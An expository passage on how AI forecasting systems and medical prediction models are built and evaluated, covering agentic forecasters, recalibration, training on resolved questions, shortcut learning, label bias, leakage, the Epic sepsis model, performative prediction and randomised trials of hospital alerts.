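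Cassi's system would start by splitting such a question into sub-questions. For the bond index, one might be whether the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, will signal a cut in interest rates, since bond prices tend to rise when rates fall. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested how much this step helps. For each of 500 questions, an *agent*, a language model that can take actions such as searching the web, wrote three to five sub-questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast these, and another model used the results to answer the main question.

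The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. All the gain came from better calibration, while discrimination became slightly worse, so a simple correction of the probabilities might have helped about as much. The research on the sub-questions also took place two days after that on the main questions, so it may have included slightly more recent news.

The next step is to search for evidence. Each agent in the AIA Forecaster chooses its own searches and uses the results to decide what to look for next. In simpler designs, the model writes a few queries at the start and receives all the results together. Cassi's system also filters its results for relevance and recency. When researchers test a system on past questions, the search must exclude anything published after the forecast date, because it may reveal the answer.

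Search matters most for recent events. Alur and colleagues ran their system on prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. On 64 markets that were open at the time of the forecast and closed soon afterwards, the system had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. The score without search is worse than that of always answering 50%. The underlying model's knowledge ended more than a year earlier, so without search it made confident guesses from old information.

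Market prices are useful evidence, but they exist only for questions that people are betting on. On the benchmark questions that came from prediction markets, giving the AIA Forecaster the current price improved its score from 0.085 to 0.075. Cassi's system compares its own answer with the price and, if they differ a lot, has a language model review the answer. This improved its score by nearly 0.01.

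An agent also needs a base rate to start from. For the bond index, the agent found that about 61% of past one-month returns had been positive. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes how to adjust such a figure. The agent converts it to odds, then multiplies the odds by a factor for each independent consideration that the base rate leaves out. A probability of 61% is odds of 0.61/0.39, or 1.56. Suppose the interest on the bonds justifies a factor of 1.2 and the risk of bad news from the Federal Reserve a factor of 0.8 (both numbers are invented). The new odds are 1.56 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 1.50, which is a probability of 60%.

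The AIA agent weighed similar considerations less formally and also arrived at 60%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) proposes another design, in which the system keeps a probability and a written summary of the evidence while it searches. Base rates are easy to find for monthly bond returns but much harder to find for events with few precedents.

### Combining several forecasts

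A forecasting system can give quite different answers to the same question on different runs, because one run may miss an important article and another may use the wrong base rate. The AIA Forecaster therefore runs ten agents independently.

Averaging the agents' forecasts reduces the error from this randomness. Suppose one agent says 50% and another says 90%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13, but the average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the two scores average 0.53 and the 70% forecast scores 0.49. Lower scores are better, so the average forecast improves on the agents' average score by 0.04 either way. It won't beat the better of the two agents, but nobody knows in advance which one that is. Averaging also doesn't remove a mistake that all the agents share, which is a real risk when they run on the same model.

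Alur and colleagues also tried having a language model read all ten forecasts and produce a final one. This did worse than a plain average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They had more success with a supervisor agent that looks for points where the forecasts disagree and runs new searches to settle them. Its revised forecast replaces the average only if the agent reports high confidence in the change.

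The table shows how different versions of the system scored on 498 questions from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark.

| Version of the AIA Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| One forecast, with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Average revised by the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Full system, with recalibration | 0.1076 |

The supervisor adds much less than the averaging or the recalibration. Cassi's system combines forecasts from different models (o3 and GPT-5 in the January version), and another language model analyses their reasoning to produce the final answer. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, gave its model search tools, generated eight forecasts and averaged them. Bastani and colleagues report that xAI's entry tied with Cassi's. A strong model can evidently do well without Cassi's extra steps, though those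 steps may still have helped Cassi, because the two entries used different underlying models.

### Recalibration

Alur and colleagues found that their system's forecasts were too close to 50%. They suspect that this caution comes from the later stages of a language model's training, in which people rate its answers. They correct it with *logistic recalibration*, also called Platt scaling, which replaces each probability p with

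p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This is the same as multiplying the logarithm of the odds by a. If a is 1, forecasts don't change. If a is greater than 1, they move away from 50% towards 0% or 100%, except for a forecast of exactly 50%, which stays the same. Alur and colleagues set a to √3 (about 1.73), a value they took from earlier research to avoid fitting a to their own test questions.

In the example above, the two agents' average was 70%. Since 0.7 to the power of 1.73 is about 0.539 and 0.3 to the same power is about 0.124, the new forecast is 0.539 / (0.539 + 0.124), or 81%. If the event happens, the Brier score falls from 0.09 to 0.035. If it doesn't, the score rises from 0.49 to 0.66. The change lowers the average score only if events the system first put at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time.

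The bond question shows that a correction can help on average and still be wrong for a particular type of question. The correction would move the agent's forecast from 60% to 67%, although the index had risen in only 61% of past months. The index did rise that month, and Alur and colleagues present the 60% as an example of excessive caution. But one outcome can't show that the forecast was too cautious, and 60% looks reasonable given the base rate. The better evidence for the correction is that it improved the average score over hundreds of questions.

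The right amount of correction also depends on the questions and the model. When Alur and colleagues chose the value of a by fitting it to an older set of questions, they scored 0.1104, worse than the 0.1076 they got with √3. Cassi doesn't recalibrate, because it finds that current language models are already broadly well calibrated.

### Training on resolved questions

Developers can also train the language model itself to forecast. This requires questions whose answers are known but aren't in the model's training data. That data ends at some date, so developers can use questions about events that happened later. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, turning old news into a large set of forecasting questions.

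The researchers started with 248,321 articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. A language model wrote three questions about each article, along with background, the exact conditions for an answer to count, and the answer. A typical question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's next prime minister by 17 July 2025. The researchers avoided yes-or-no questions for most of the training because a model can get half of them right with bad reasoning and be rewarded for it.

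A second language model discarded questions that the article didn't clearly answer, chose the best of those left, and rewrote any that gave away the answer. Only 52,183 of the original 744,963 questions passed all the filters. Training on questions with the giveaways left in made the forecasting model worse.

For each question, the model being trained gives its best answer and a probability q that this answer is right. The program samples several attempts, rewards them according to the outcome, and adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. The reward has two parts:

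- **Accuracy:** 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one.
- **Brier reward:** 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer, −q² for a wrong one.

The Brier part of the reward encourages honest probabilities. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the stated probability is q, the average Brier reward is 2pq − q². This reaches its maximum, p², when q equals p. The accuracy part doesn't depend on q, so adding it doesn't change the best q.

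The accuracy part of the reward is meant to encourage the model to attempt hard questions. If the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, the Brier part alone gives an average reward of only 0.0025, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. Adding the accuracy part raises the average to 0.0525. In the experiments, a model trained on the Brier part alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, compared with about 4% for a model trained on both parts. Rewarding only accuracy led to badly calibrated forecasts.

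The resulting model, OpenForecaster8B, has 8 billion adjustable settings. Chandak and colleagues tested it on 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, with the questions drawn from news outlets not used in its training. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, although some larger models gave more correct answers. Training another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same training questions raised its accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

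### Why the training signal thins out

Each question gives the model only one outcome to learn from, and luck accounts for much of that outcome. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% will have an average Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), and one who says 60% will average 0.22. On a single question, luck typically moves the difference between their scores by about 0.09, nine times the true gap. It takes about 340 such independent questions for the gap to reach twice its standard error. Training therefore needs many resolved questions, and fewer are available at longer horizons.

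The time between the end of the model's knowledge and the present limits how far ahead the questions can look. If the knowledge ended 24 months ago, one-month questions can start at any time in the first 23 months of that gap, but one-year questions must start in the first 12. Questions that run for more than two years have no answers yet. Chandak and colleagues decided against waiting for new events because it was too slow even for short-term questions. Their system used news up to one month before each answer was due, so its results provide little evidence about forecasts made years ahead.

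Using a model trained only on older text would widen the gap, but it would not add to the historical record. Eighty years of records contain 960 separate one-month periods but only four separate twenty-year periods. Asking many questions about each period adds less information than the number of questions suggests, because a single war or financial crisis can affect most of the answers. Medical predictors have a large advantage over forecasters of the world economy, who have only one history to study. One person's illness usually has little effect on a stranger's, so UK Biobank supplied Delphi-2M with hundreds of thousands of nearly separate histories.

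Chandak and colleagues looked at forecasts for events up to 2028, but they could test only whether the forecasts were consistent with one another. Training reduced one measure of inconsistency by 44% and another by 19%, but the probabilities could still be systematically too high or too low. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that researchers still need to learn how AI forecasters' success declines on questions unlike the traditional ones.

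The systems also answer questions about the distant future. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a commercial forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it returned a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. Its reasons included that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that people might not bother with regular nasal sprays to prevent a mild illness. A second company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could have drawn on the same published reasons for pessimism, so it is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be.

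## How can a predictor score well and still be wrong?

A high test score shows that a predictor can reproduce the labels in the test data, but its users want correct answers about new people, often in places its builders never studied. Several faults can make a predictor with a high score give wrong answers about those people. Some of these faults raise the score, so they can go unnoticed for years. A doctor who can do the same task may catch such a fault by looking at the case, but this check isn't available when nobody can do the task.

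### Shortcuts: recognising the source instead of the disease

In 2020, many research groups published neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar networks to see what they learn. Like the earlier groups, they took X-rays of people with and without COVID-19 from different sources. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. A network could therefore separate the positive images from the negative ones using any consistent difference between the sources. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no dependable link to the disease is called a *shortcut*.

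The networks did well on new X-rays from the same two sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. To find out why, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the small letter that marks the patient's left or right side.

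A highlighted area is only a clue, so the researchers tested it by swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. When they swapped random patches of the same size instead, at most 4 in 1,000 swaps had a larger effect.

External validation exposed these networks, but it catches only shortcuts that stop working at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can also recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, and that this ability carries over to other hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that only recognises men will do better than chance in both tests.

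Choosing more similar sources did not solve the problem. The researchers also trained networks on Spanish images alone. The positives and negatives came from the same region, but from partly different hospitals and years. These networks did well on new Spanish images and poorly on the first collection.

Later researchers have tried to find shortcuts in a dataset before training a predictor on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes "detectives", networks that each respond to one known artefact, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate the positive images from the negative ones, a predictor could use that artefact as a shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain shortcuts that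 the detectives were not built to find.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes software that screens large collections of X-rays and picks out images for people to check. Its developers note that shortcuts are not limited to COVID-19 or to one type of network, and that more data does not necessarily help.

### Labels that stand for something else

A predictor can also predict its label accurately and still be wrong, because the label differs slightly from what matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The program predicted each patient's future health costs, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for need because sick people usually cost more to treat.

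Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients because access to care was unequal. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting this disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Testing the program against costs could not have revealed the problem. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees specialists and costs $10,000 a year, while the other cannot get appointments and costs $6,000. A perfect cost predictor would rank the first patient higher, and a test against costs would find no error. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing signs of uncontrolled illness among patients with the same score. The remedy is to train the program on a label closer to illness itself.

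Most of the medical predictors described earlier use recorded diagnoses as labels, and these have a similar weakness. A person gets a diagnosis only if someone orders a test, so many people whose records look healthy have not been tested. Researchers call these *selective labels* because an earlier human decision determined who has one. According to *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026), about 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure have no diagnosis.

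Researchers developed a correction for uneven testing and tried it on chronic kidney disease, which usually causes no symptoms early on. Doctors can find the disease with a urine test, but they order it mainly for people already known to be at risk. Among 123,460 UK Biobank participants, the odds of getting the test in any six months were about ten times higher for people with diabetes. A model trained on these records underestimates the risk for everyone else, because doctors rarely tested them for the disease.

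The correction treats each person's true condition (no disease, early or late) as hidden and estimates it from two kinds of evidence. Negative tests show how often doctors test each group. The stage at diagnosis shows how long the disease went unnoticed, because doctors find a larger share of cases late in groups they seldom test. The researchers estimated that the early stage lasts four years on average and that people who are healthy or in that stage have a 2.5% chance of being tested in any six-month period. At that rate, only about 18% of people would be tested during four years of early disease.

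For each undiagnosed person outside the best-monitored group, the method then estimates the chance that doctors would have found the disease if they had tested that person as often as people in that group. It fills in missing diagnoses at random according to those chances, and the researchers train an ordinary predictor on the completed data.

By this estimate, people without diabetes would have had 55% more diagnoses than a standard predictor forecast. With the corrected predictor, the difference was 1%. The 1% figure is weak evidence because the researchers checked both predictors against diagnoses that the method itself had filled in. Their simulations are a better test because the true disease status is known. In them, a standard predictor underestimated cases in the under-tested group by a factor of 1.34, and the correction brought this factor close to 1. When the simulated test missed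 a tenth of early cases, the correction reduced the factor only to 1.20.

Hiding sensitive facts (sex, ethnicity and neighbourhood deprivation) from the model didn't help. A predictor without access to them underestimated the risk for people without diabetes just as badly as the standard one.

### Leakage across the sciences

Leakage occurs when a model is given information it would not have in real use. It is usually harder to spot than in the study of children's leg pain, where one column held the answer. Suppose researchers have 20 patients, half of whom relapse, and measurements of 10,000 genes that are high or low at random. About 13 of the genes will match the outcome in at least 17 patients by luck alone.

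If researchers use patients' outcomes to pick genes for a model and only then set some patients aside for testing, the test patients' outcomes have already influenced the choice. The model may seem at least 85% accurate in the test, but it will be right only half the time on new patients. Researchers can avoid this by setting the test patients aside before doing anything else with the data.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collected reviews that had found leakage in 17 research fields, affecting 329 papers. The 2023 journal version counts 294 papers. Princeton University's running list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These counts do not measure how common leakage is, since reviewers tend to look where they suspect trouble, but they do show that it is not confined to a few careless groups.

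Kapoor and Narayanan also checked studies that predict civil wars. They found that complex machine-learning models were not substantively better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method. The complex models had seemed far better, but leakage explained the advantage in every paper that claimed one.

Readers could not have found any of these errors from the papers alone. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" explaining how they avoided each of eight types of leakage. Peer review doesn't reliably catch leaks either. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited over 600 times before anyone discovered its leak.

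### A sepsis alarm in new hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how several of these faults can occur together. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly, so hospitals want early warning. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites. When University of Michigan researchers tested the model on their own patients in 2021, its AUC was 0.63 and only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Part of the gap came from the labels, because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers considered those too imprecise and used a clinical definition. One of them said that Epic's analysis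 was not wrong but that "we differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis".

Later tests confirmed that the model did worse than Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) gives a pooled AUC of 0.65. Across studies, the AUC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. This is probably because warning signs stand out less when most patients are already very ill.

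The model also had a leak, because it used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the doctor may learn nothing new from an alert that follows the order.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits.

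The researchers then repeated the test using only scores from before a doctor's first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, since any of these orders suggests the doctor already suspected sepsis. The new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so most of its performance did not depend on the doctors' suspicions.

To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new version still needed an alarm threshold of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The researchers also had to leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients.

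Ideally, such a drop would be known before a model reaches hospitals. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) presents a method for estimating how much worse a predictor could do in a wider population. Its motivating example is Epic's first model, which was trained on data from three health systems. The method takes the predictor's errors at the original hospital and adjusts them in two ways.

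- **Factors known for the whole population.** Suppose 20% of the hospital's patients are poor, compared with 50% of the country, and the predictor's average error is 0.4 for poor patients and 0.2 for the rest. The average is 0.24 at the hospital, but with the country's mix of patients it would be 0.30.
- **Factors recorded in detail only at the hospital.** Disability might be an example. Suppose a certain combination of symptoms and outcome occurs in 2% of the hospital's poor patients but in 6% of those who are also disabled. Since the country may have many more disabled people, the method assumes the worst and counts errors on that combination three times.

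Because every combination gets its own worst case, the estimate should be at least as high as the true error. Liu and colleagues tested this on health data from 255,612 Americans by simulating who would end up in a hospital's records. The estimate was a valid upper limit in 97% of tasks, compared with 82% for the next best method, and was seldom far too high.

The guarantee depends on the data containing every factor that affects which patients are included, and on every kind of patient in the wider population also appearing at the hospital. In small samples, some kinds of patient are often missing, and the estimate can then be too low. The method also cannot account in advance for a hospital that treats or records the same patients differently.

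Even a test at the new hospital can mislead if it gives only an overall score. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) sort the new patients by how closely they resemble the original ones. They train a network to compress and reconstruct the original patients' data, and they count a new patient as less similar the worse the network reconstructs that patient's data. When they applied this to Dutch heart-valve patients, they sometimes found good performance on patients like the original ones despite a poor overall score, and serious weaknesses in particular groups despite an acceptable one.

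### Rare diseases and false alarms

A predictor with none of these faults can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, as REDMOD would be if only one in 1,000 of the people scanned were going to develop pancreatic cancer. A test with far fewer false alarms than REDMOD has the same problem. For example, nearly all its alarms would be false if 100 people out of 100,000 had a certain cancer and the test had a sensitivity of 70% (it flags 70% of those with the cancer) and a specificity of 95% (it clears 95% of those without it).

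| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancer** | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| **No cancer** | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Of the 5,065 people flagged, only 70 have the cancer. Being flagged still raises a person's chance of having it from 0.1% to 1.4%, but that may be too little to justify a biopsy. The test also misses 30 people who have the cancer.

The usual scores don't show this. The test gives the right answer for 95% of people, but a test that never flagged anyone would be right for 99.9%. The AUC doesn't show the problem either, because it doesn't depend on how common the disease is. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the health system with the highest AUC, 0.92, had alarms that were correct for 20% of the patients flagged. Another had an AUC of only 0.85, but its alarms were correct for 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

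The specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.93% for half of the alarms in the cancer example to be correct. Testing only people at higher risk, as REDMOD's developers plan to do, is often easier. If 1% of them had the cancer, about 12% of this test's alarms would be correct. A second test also helps. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, both tests would flag 49 people with the cancer and about 250 without it, so 16% of the double alarms would be correct. But two networks trained on the same scans may share a shortcut, in which case the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

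### When nobody can see that the reason is wrong

When saliency maps highlighted the side markers, anyone could see that the COVID-19 networks had gone wrong, because a letter in the corner of an X-ray is not a sign of disease. People who cannot do a task themselves can't make that judgement, because they don't know what a good reason would look like.

*An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence* (2022) describes 38 X-rays that a radiologist had originally read as normal, although laboratory tests had confirmed COVID-19 in the patients. A network flagged 17 of the X-rays. It may have detected early disease or used a shortcut, and looking at the X-rays again won't settle which, because people can't see either one.

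In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) give the clearest evidence that networks use information experts can't see. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believed to be almost impossible. On X-rays, the networks achieved an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99, including in tests at other hospitals.

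Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out how the networks did it. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and a model combining age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. Removing bone density information made little difference. One ninth of the image was usually enough, and the networks still worked on images filtered so heavily that a person could not make out any anatomy. The researchers could not identify any feature that explained the result.

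Suppose doctors miss a disease more often in Black patients than in others. A network trained on those doctors' diagnoses could infer race from the image and lower its estimates for Black patients, even if it was never trained to predict race. It could then pass a test at another hospital with the same pattern of missed diagnoses, because its low estimates would match the faulty labels there too.

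It is uncertain how widely this applies. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks predicted race much less accurately from heart ultrasound videos and did not do well at other institutions. They seemed to rely on known differences between the patient groups. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

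People can still test a predictor for shortcuts without knowing what the right reason for its predictions would be. They can alter a suspected shortcut, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers, or test the predictor only on patients who share the suspected feature, such as those scanned on the same machine. These tests can expose a shortcut that someone has thought of. Hospitals can also compare a predictor's errors between racial groups without understanding the image, but they need correct outcomes for each group, and unequal diagnosis can distort those too.

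## How do you test a prediction that changes what people do?

The tests described so far compare a prediction with what happened later. This works on old records because nobody had seen the prediction when the events happened. Once a predictor is in use, people act on its output, and their actions can change the outcome testers use to grade it. A doctor who reads that a patient will probably die may try a stronger treatment, or may stop treatment as pointless. Either way, the patient's death or survival no longer shows what would have happened without the prediction.

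### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. The paper's main example is a bank that estimates each borrower's risk of default. The bank charges high-risk borrowers more interest, and the higher payments make them more likely to default, so the forecast helps cause the defaults it predicts. A crime forecast can have the opposite effect, because police may go to the predicted location and deter the crime.

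Let θ be the settings of a model, Z a case (a person's features and outcome), and ℓ(Z; θ) the model's loss on that case. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction, they come from D(θ), which depends on the model in use. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the cases that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z from D(θ)

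Changing the model's parameters, θ, changes both its forecasts and the outcomes that testers score them against. Old records can't supply the average score for the new parameters, because people were acting on a different model, or on none, when those outcomes occurred.

The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and people react only weakly to changes in the model. They call the resulting model *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining it on the data that results from its use would give the same model again. If people react strongly, retraining may never converge. Suppose an event always happens when its forecast probability is below 50% and never happens otherwise. After a low forecast the event happens, so the retrained model predicts 100%. The event then stops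 happening, so the next model predicts 0%, and the cycle repeats.

A stable model doesn't always have the best score. Suppose a borrower's true chance of default is 60% plus a fifth of whatever the bank forecasts (an invented version of one of the paper's examples). A forecast of 75% is stable because it produces a default rate of 75%, and its Brier score is 0.188. A forecast of 83% produces a default rate of 76.6%. That forecast is more than six points too high, but its Brier score is slightly better, at 0.183, because the exaggeration pushes more borrowers into default and makes the outcome easier to predict.

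*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be calibrated on the outcomes it produces and still have the highest performative risk of all the models compared.

### Harm that improves the score

A medical prediction can lead to patients' deaths and look more accurate because of them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out when this happens.

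Suppose a hospital has always given a burdensome treatment to everyone with a certain illness. A model trained on its records flags 100 patients as having a 40% risk of death and puts another 100 at 20%. The hospital decides not to treat the flagged patients because the treatment seems to do them little good. Without it, their risk is 60%, but nobody knows this because the records contain no untreated patients.

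| | Deaths among 100 flagged | Deaths among 100 others | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before: everyone treated** | 40 | 20 | 0.62 |
| **After: flagged patients untreated** | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die, and the model's AUC rises because the two groups now differ more. A hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, a hospital might reserve radiotherapy for the patients expected to live longest, who tend to have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital would be treating the wrong patients. The case is hypothetical, although doctors do use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

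The proof assumes that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, that the model sorts patients into two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital gives it only to patients with the better outlook, the AUC can't fall. This holds regardless of how the model did on old data, so even a successful external validation offers no protection. In simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. Hospitals usually treat some patients and not others, a case the paper leaves to later work.

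A calibration check would have revealed the problem in the example, since the model forecast 40 deaths in the flagged group and 60 occurred. van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A useful model should therefore lose some calibration. But a hospital that notices the loss may retrain the model. The new version would give the flagged patients a 60% risk, which would be correct for untreated patients and would seem to confirm that treating them is futile. It would also be performatively stable, so further retraining would never reveal the mistake.

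*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this might happen with ECMO, a scarce and risky therapy in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refused ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival was below 10%, it might exclude all stem-cell transplant recipients. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of them, the hospital would never learn this from its own data.

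It is hard to tell how often such things happen in practice. Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) studied how hospital doctors responded to AI alerts about patients at high risk of death in *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* When doctors agreed with an alert, they were much more likely to refer the patient to palliative care or change the resuscitation instructions. These may have been the right decisions for patients who were dying anyway, but they could also make a mistaken alert come true.

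*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced. This can help only while some doctors still treat patients for whom the model predicts a poor outcome.

### A correct warning that looks false

Now suppose the hospital initially treats nobody. Of 200 patients, the model flags 100 who have a 60% risk of death, and the other 100 have a 20% risk. The AUC is 0.71. The hospital then starts treating the flagged patients, which cuts their risk to 20%. Forty fewer people die, but both groups now have the same death rate, so the AUC falls to 0.5.

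Of the 100 flagged patients, 80 survive. About half of those 80 are alive because of the alarm, but nobody can tell which ones. All 80 count as false alarms, so a hospital that judged the model by its accuracy would stop using it.

van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect might be behind some poor results after deployment, and they mention the University of Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis model. It is only a possibility in that case, because a model that transfers badly to a new hospital would also get a low AUC. Knowing the earlier treatment policy helps to interpret a change in AUC. They list eight combinations of earlier policy, type of outcome and direction of change. The AUC rises in four of them, and in two of those four the model did harm.

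### What a randomised trial measures

A randomised trial tests whether patients do better when their doctors see the predictions, whereas an accuracy test only checks whether the predictions match what happened to patients under the care they received. Researchers decide at random which patients or doctors get the system, then compare deaths or another outcome between the groups. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so the group without the system shows how the other group would have fared without it.

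van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising caregivers, so that some have the model and others do not. If the same doctor treats patients in both groups, what the doctor learns from the alerts may also change the care of patients without them.

Comparing results before and after a hospital adopts a system is easier but less reliable. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) describes a study of alerts for deteriorating patients in 11 hospitals. The death rate among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after the researchers adjusted for differences in the patients' risk. The adjustment can't account for differences that nobody recorded, or for other improvements in care over the same period.

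Researchers can also try to estimate from ordinary records what a different treatment would have done. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions this requires. One is that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the outcome. This assumption fails if, for example, doctors judge by eye that a patient is frail and don't write it down. Another is that every kind of patient had some chance of getting each treatment. The hospital that treated everyone violates this assumption, so no analysis of its records alone could have found the 60% risk without treatment.

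### Trials of hospital alerts

Few trials have tested whether a medical AI system saves lives. Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving* reviewed all 88 randomised trials of medical AI published by early 2024 and found none whose main goal was reducing deaths. Most measured an intermediate result, such as finding a polyp in the colon.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first to do so, a trial in two Taiwanese hospitals. Doctors normally read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of particular heart problems. The researchers used a neural network that estimates from the ECG how likely the patient is to die of any cause. It warned the doctor if the patient's risk score was higher than 95% of scores in an earlier reference population. About 10% of the hospitals'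 patients scored above that threshold, since people in hospital are sicker than average.

The trial included 15,965 patients and 39 doctors. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates over time, was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a large benefit to almost none.

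A real effect is more likely because most of the reduction came from patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.90), who received more intensive care if their doctors got the alert. Among these patients, deaths from heart disease were 0.2% with alerts and 2.4% without. A drop that large is hard to believe. If a tenth of each group was high-risk, those rates amount to roughly 2 deaths with alerts and 19 without, and the confidence interval for the hazard ratio is very wide (0.01 to 0.56).

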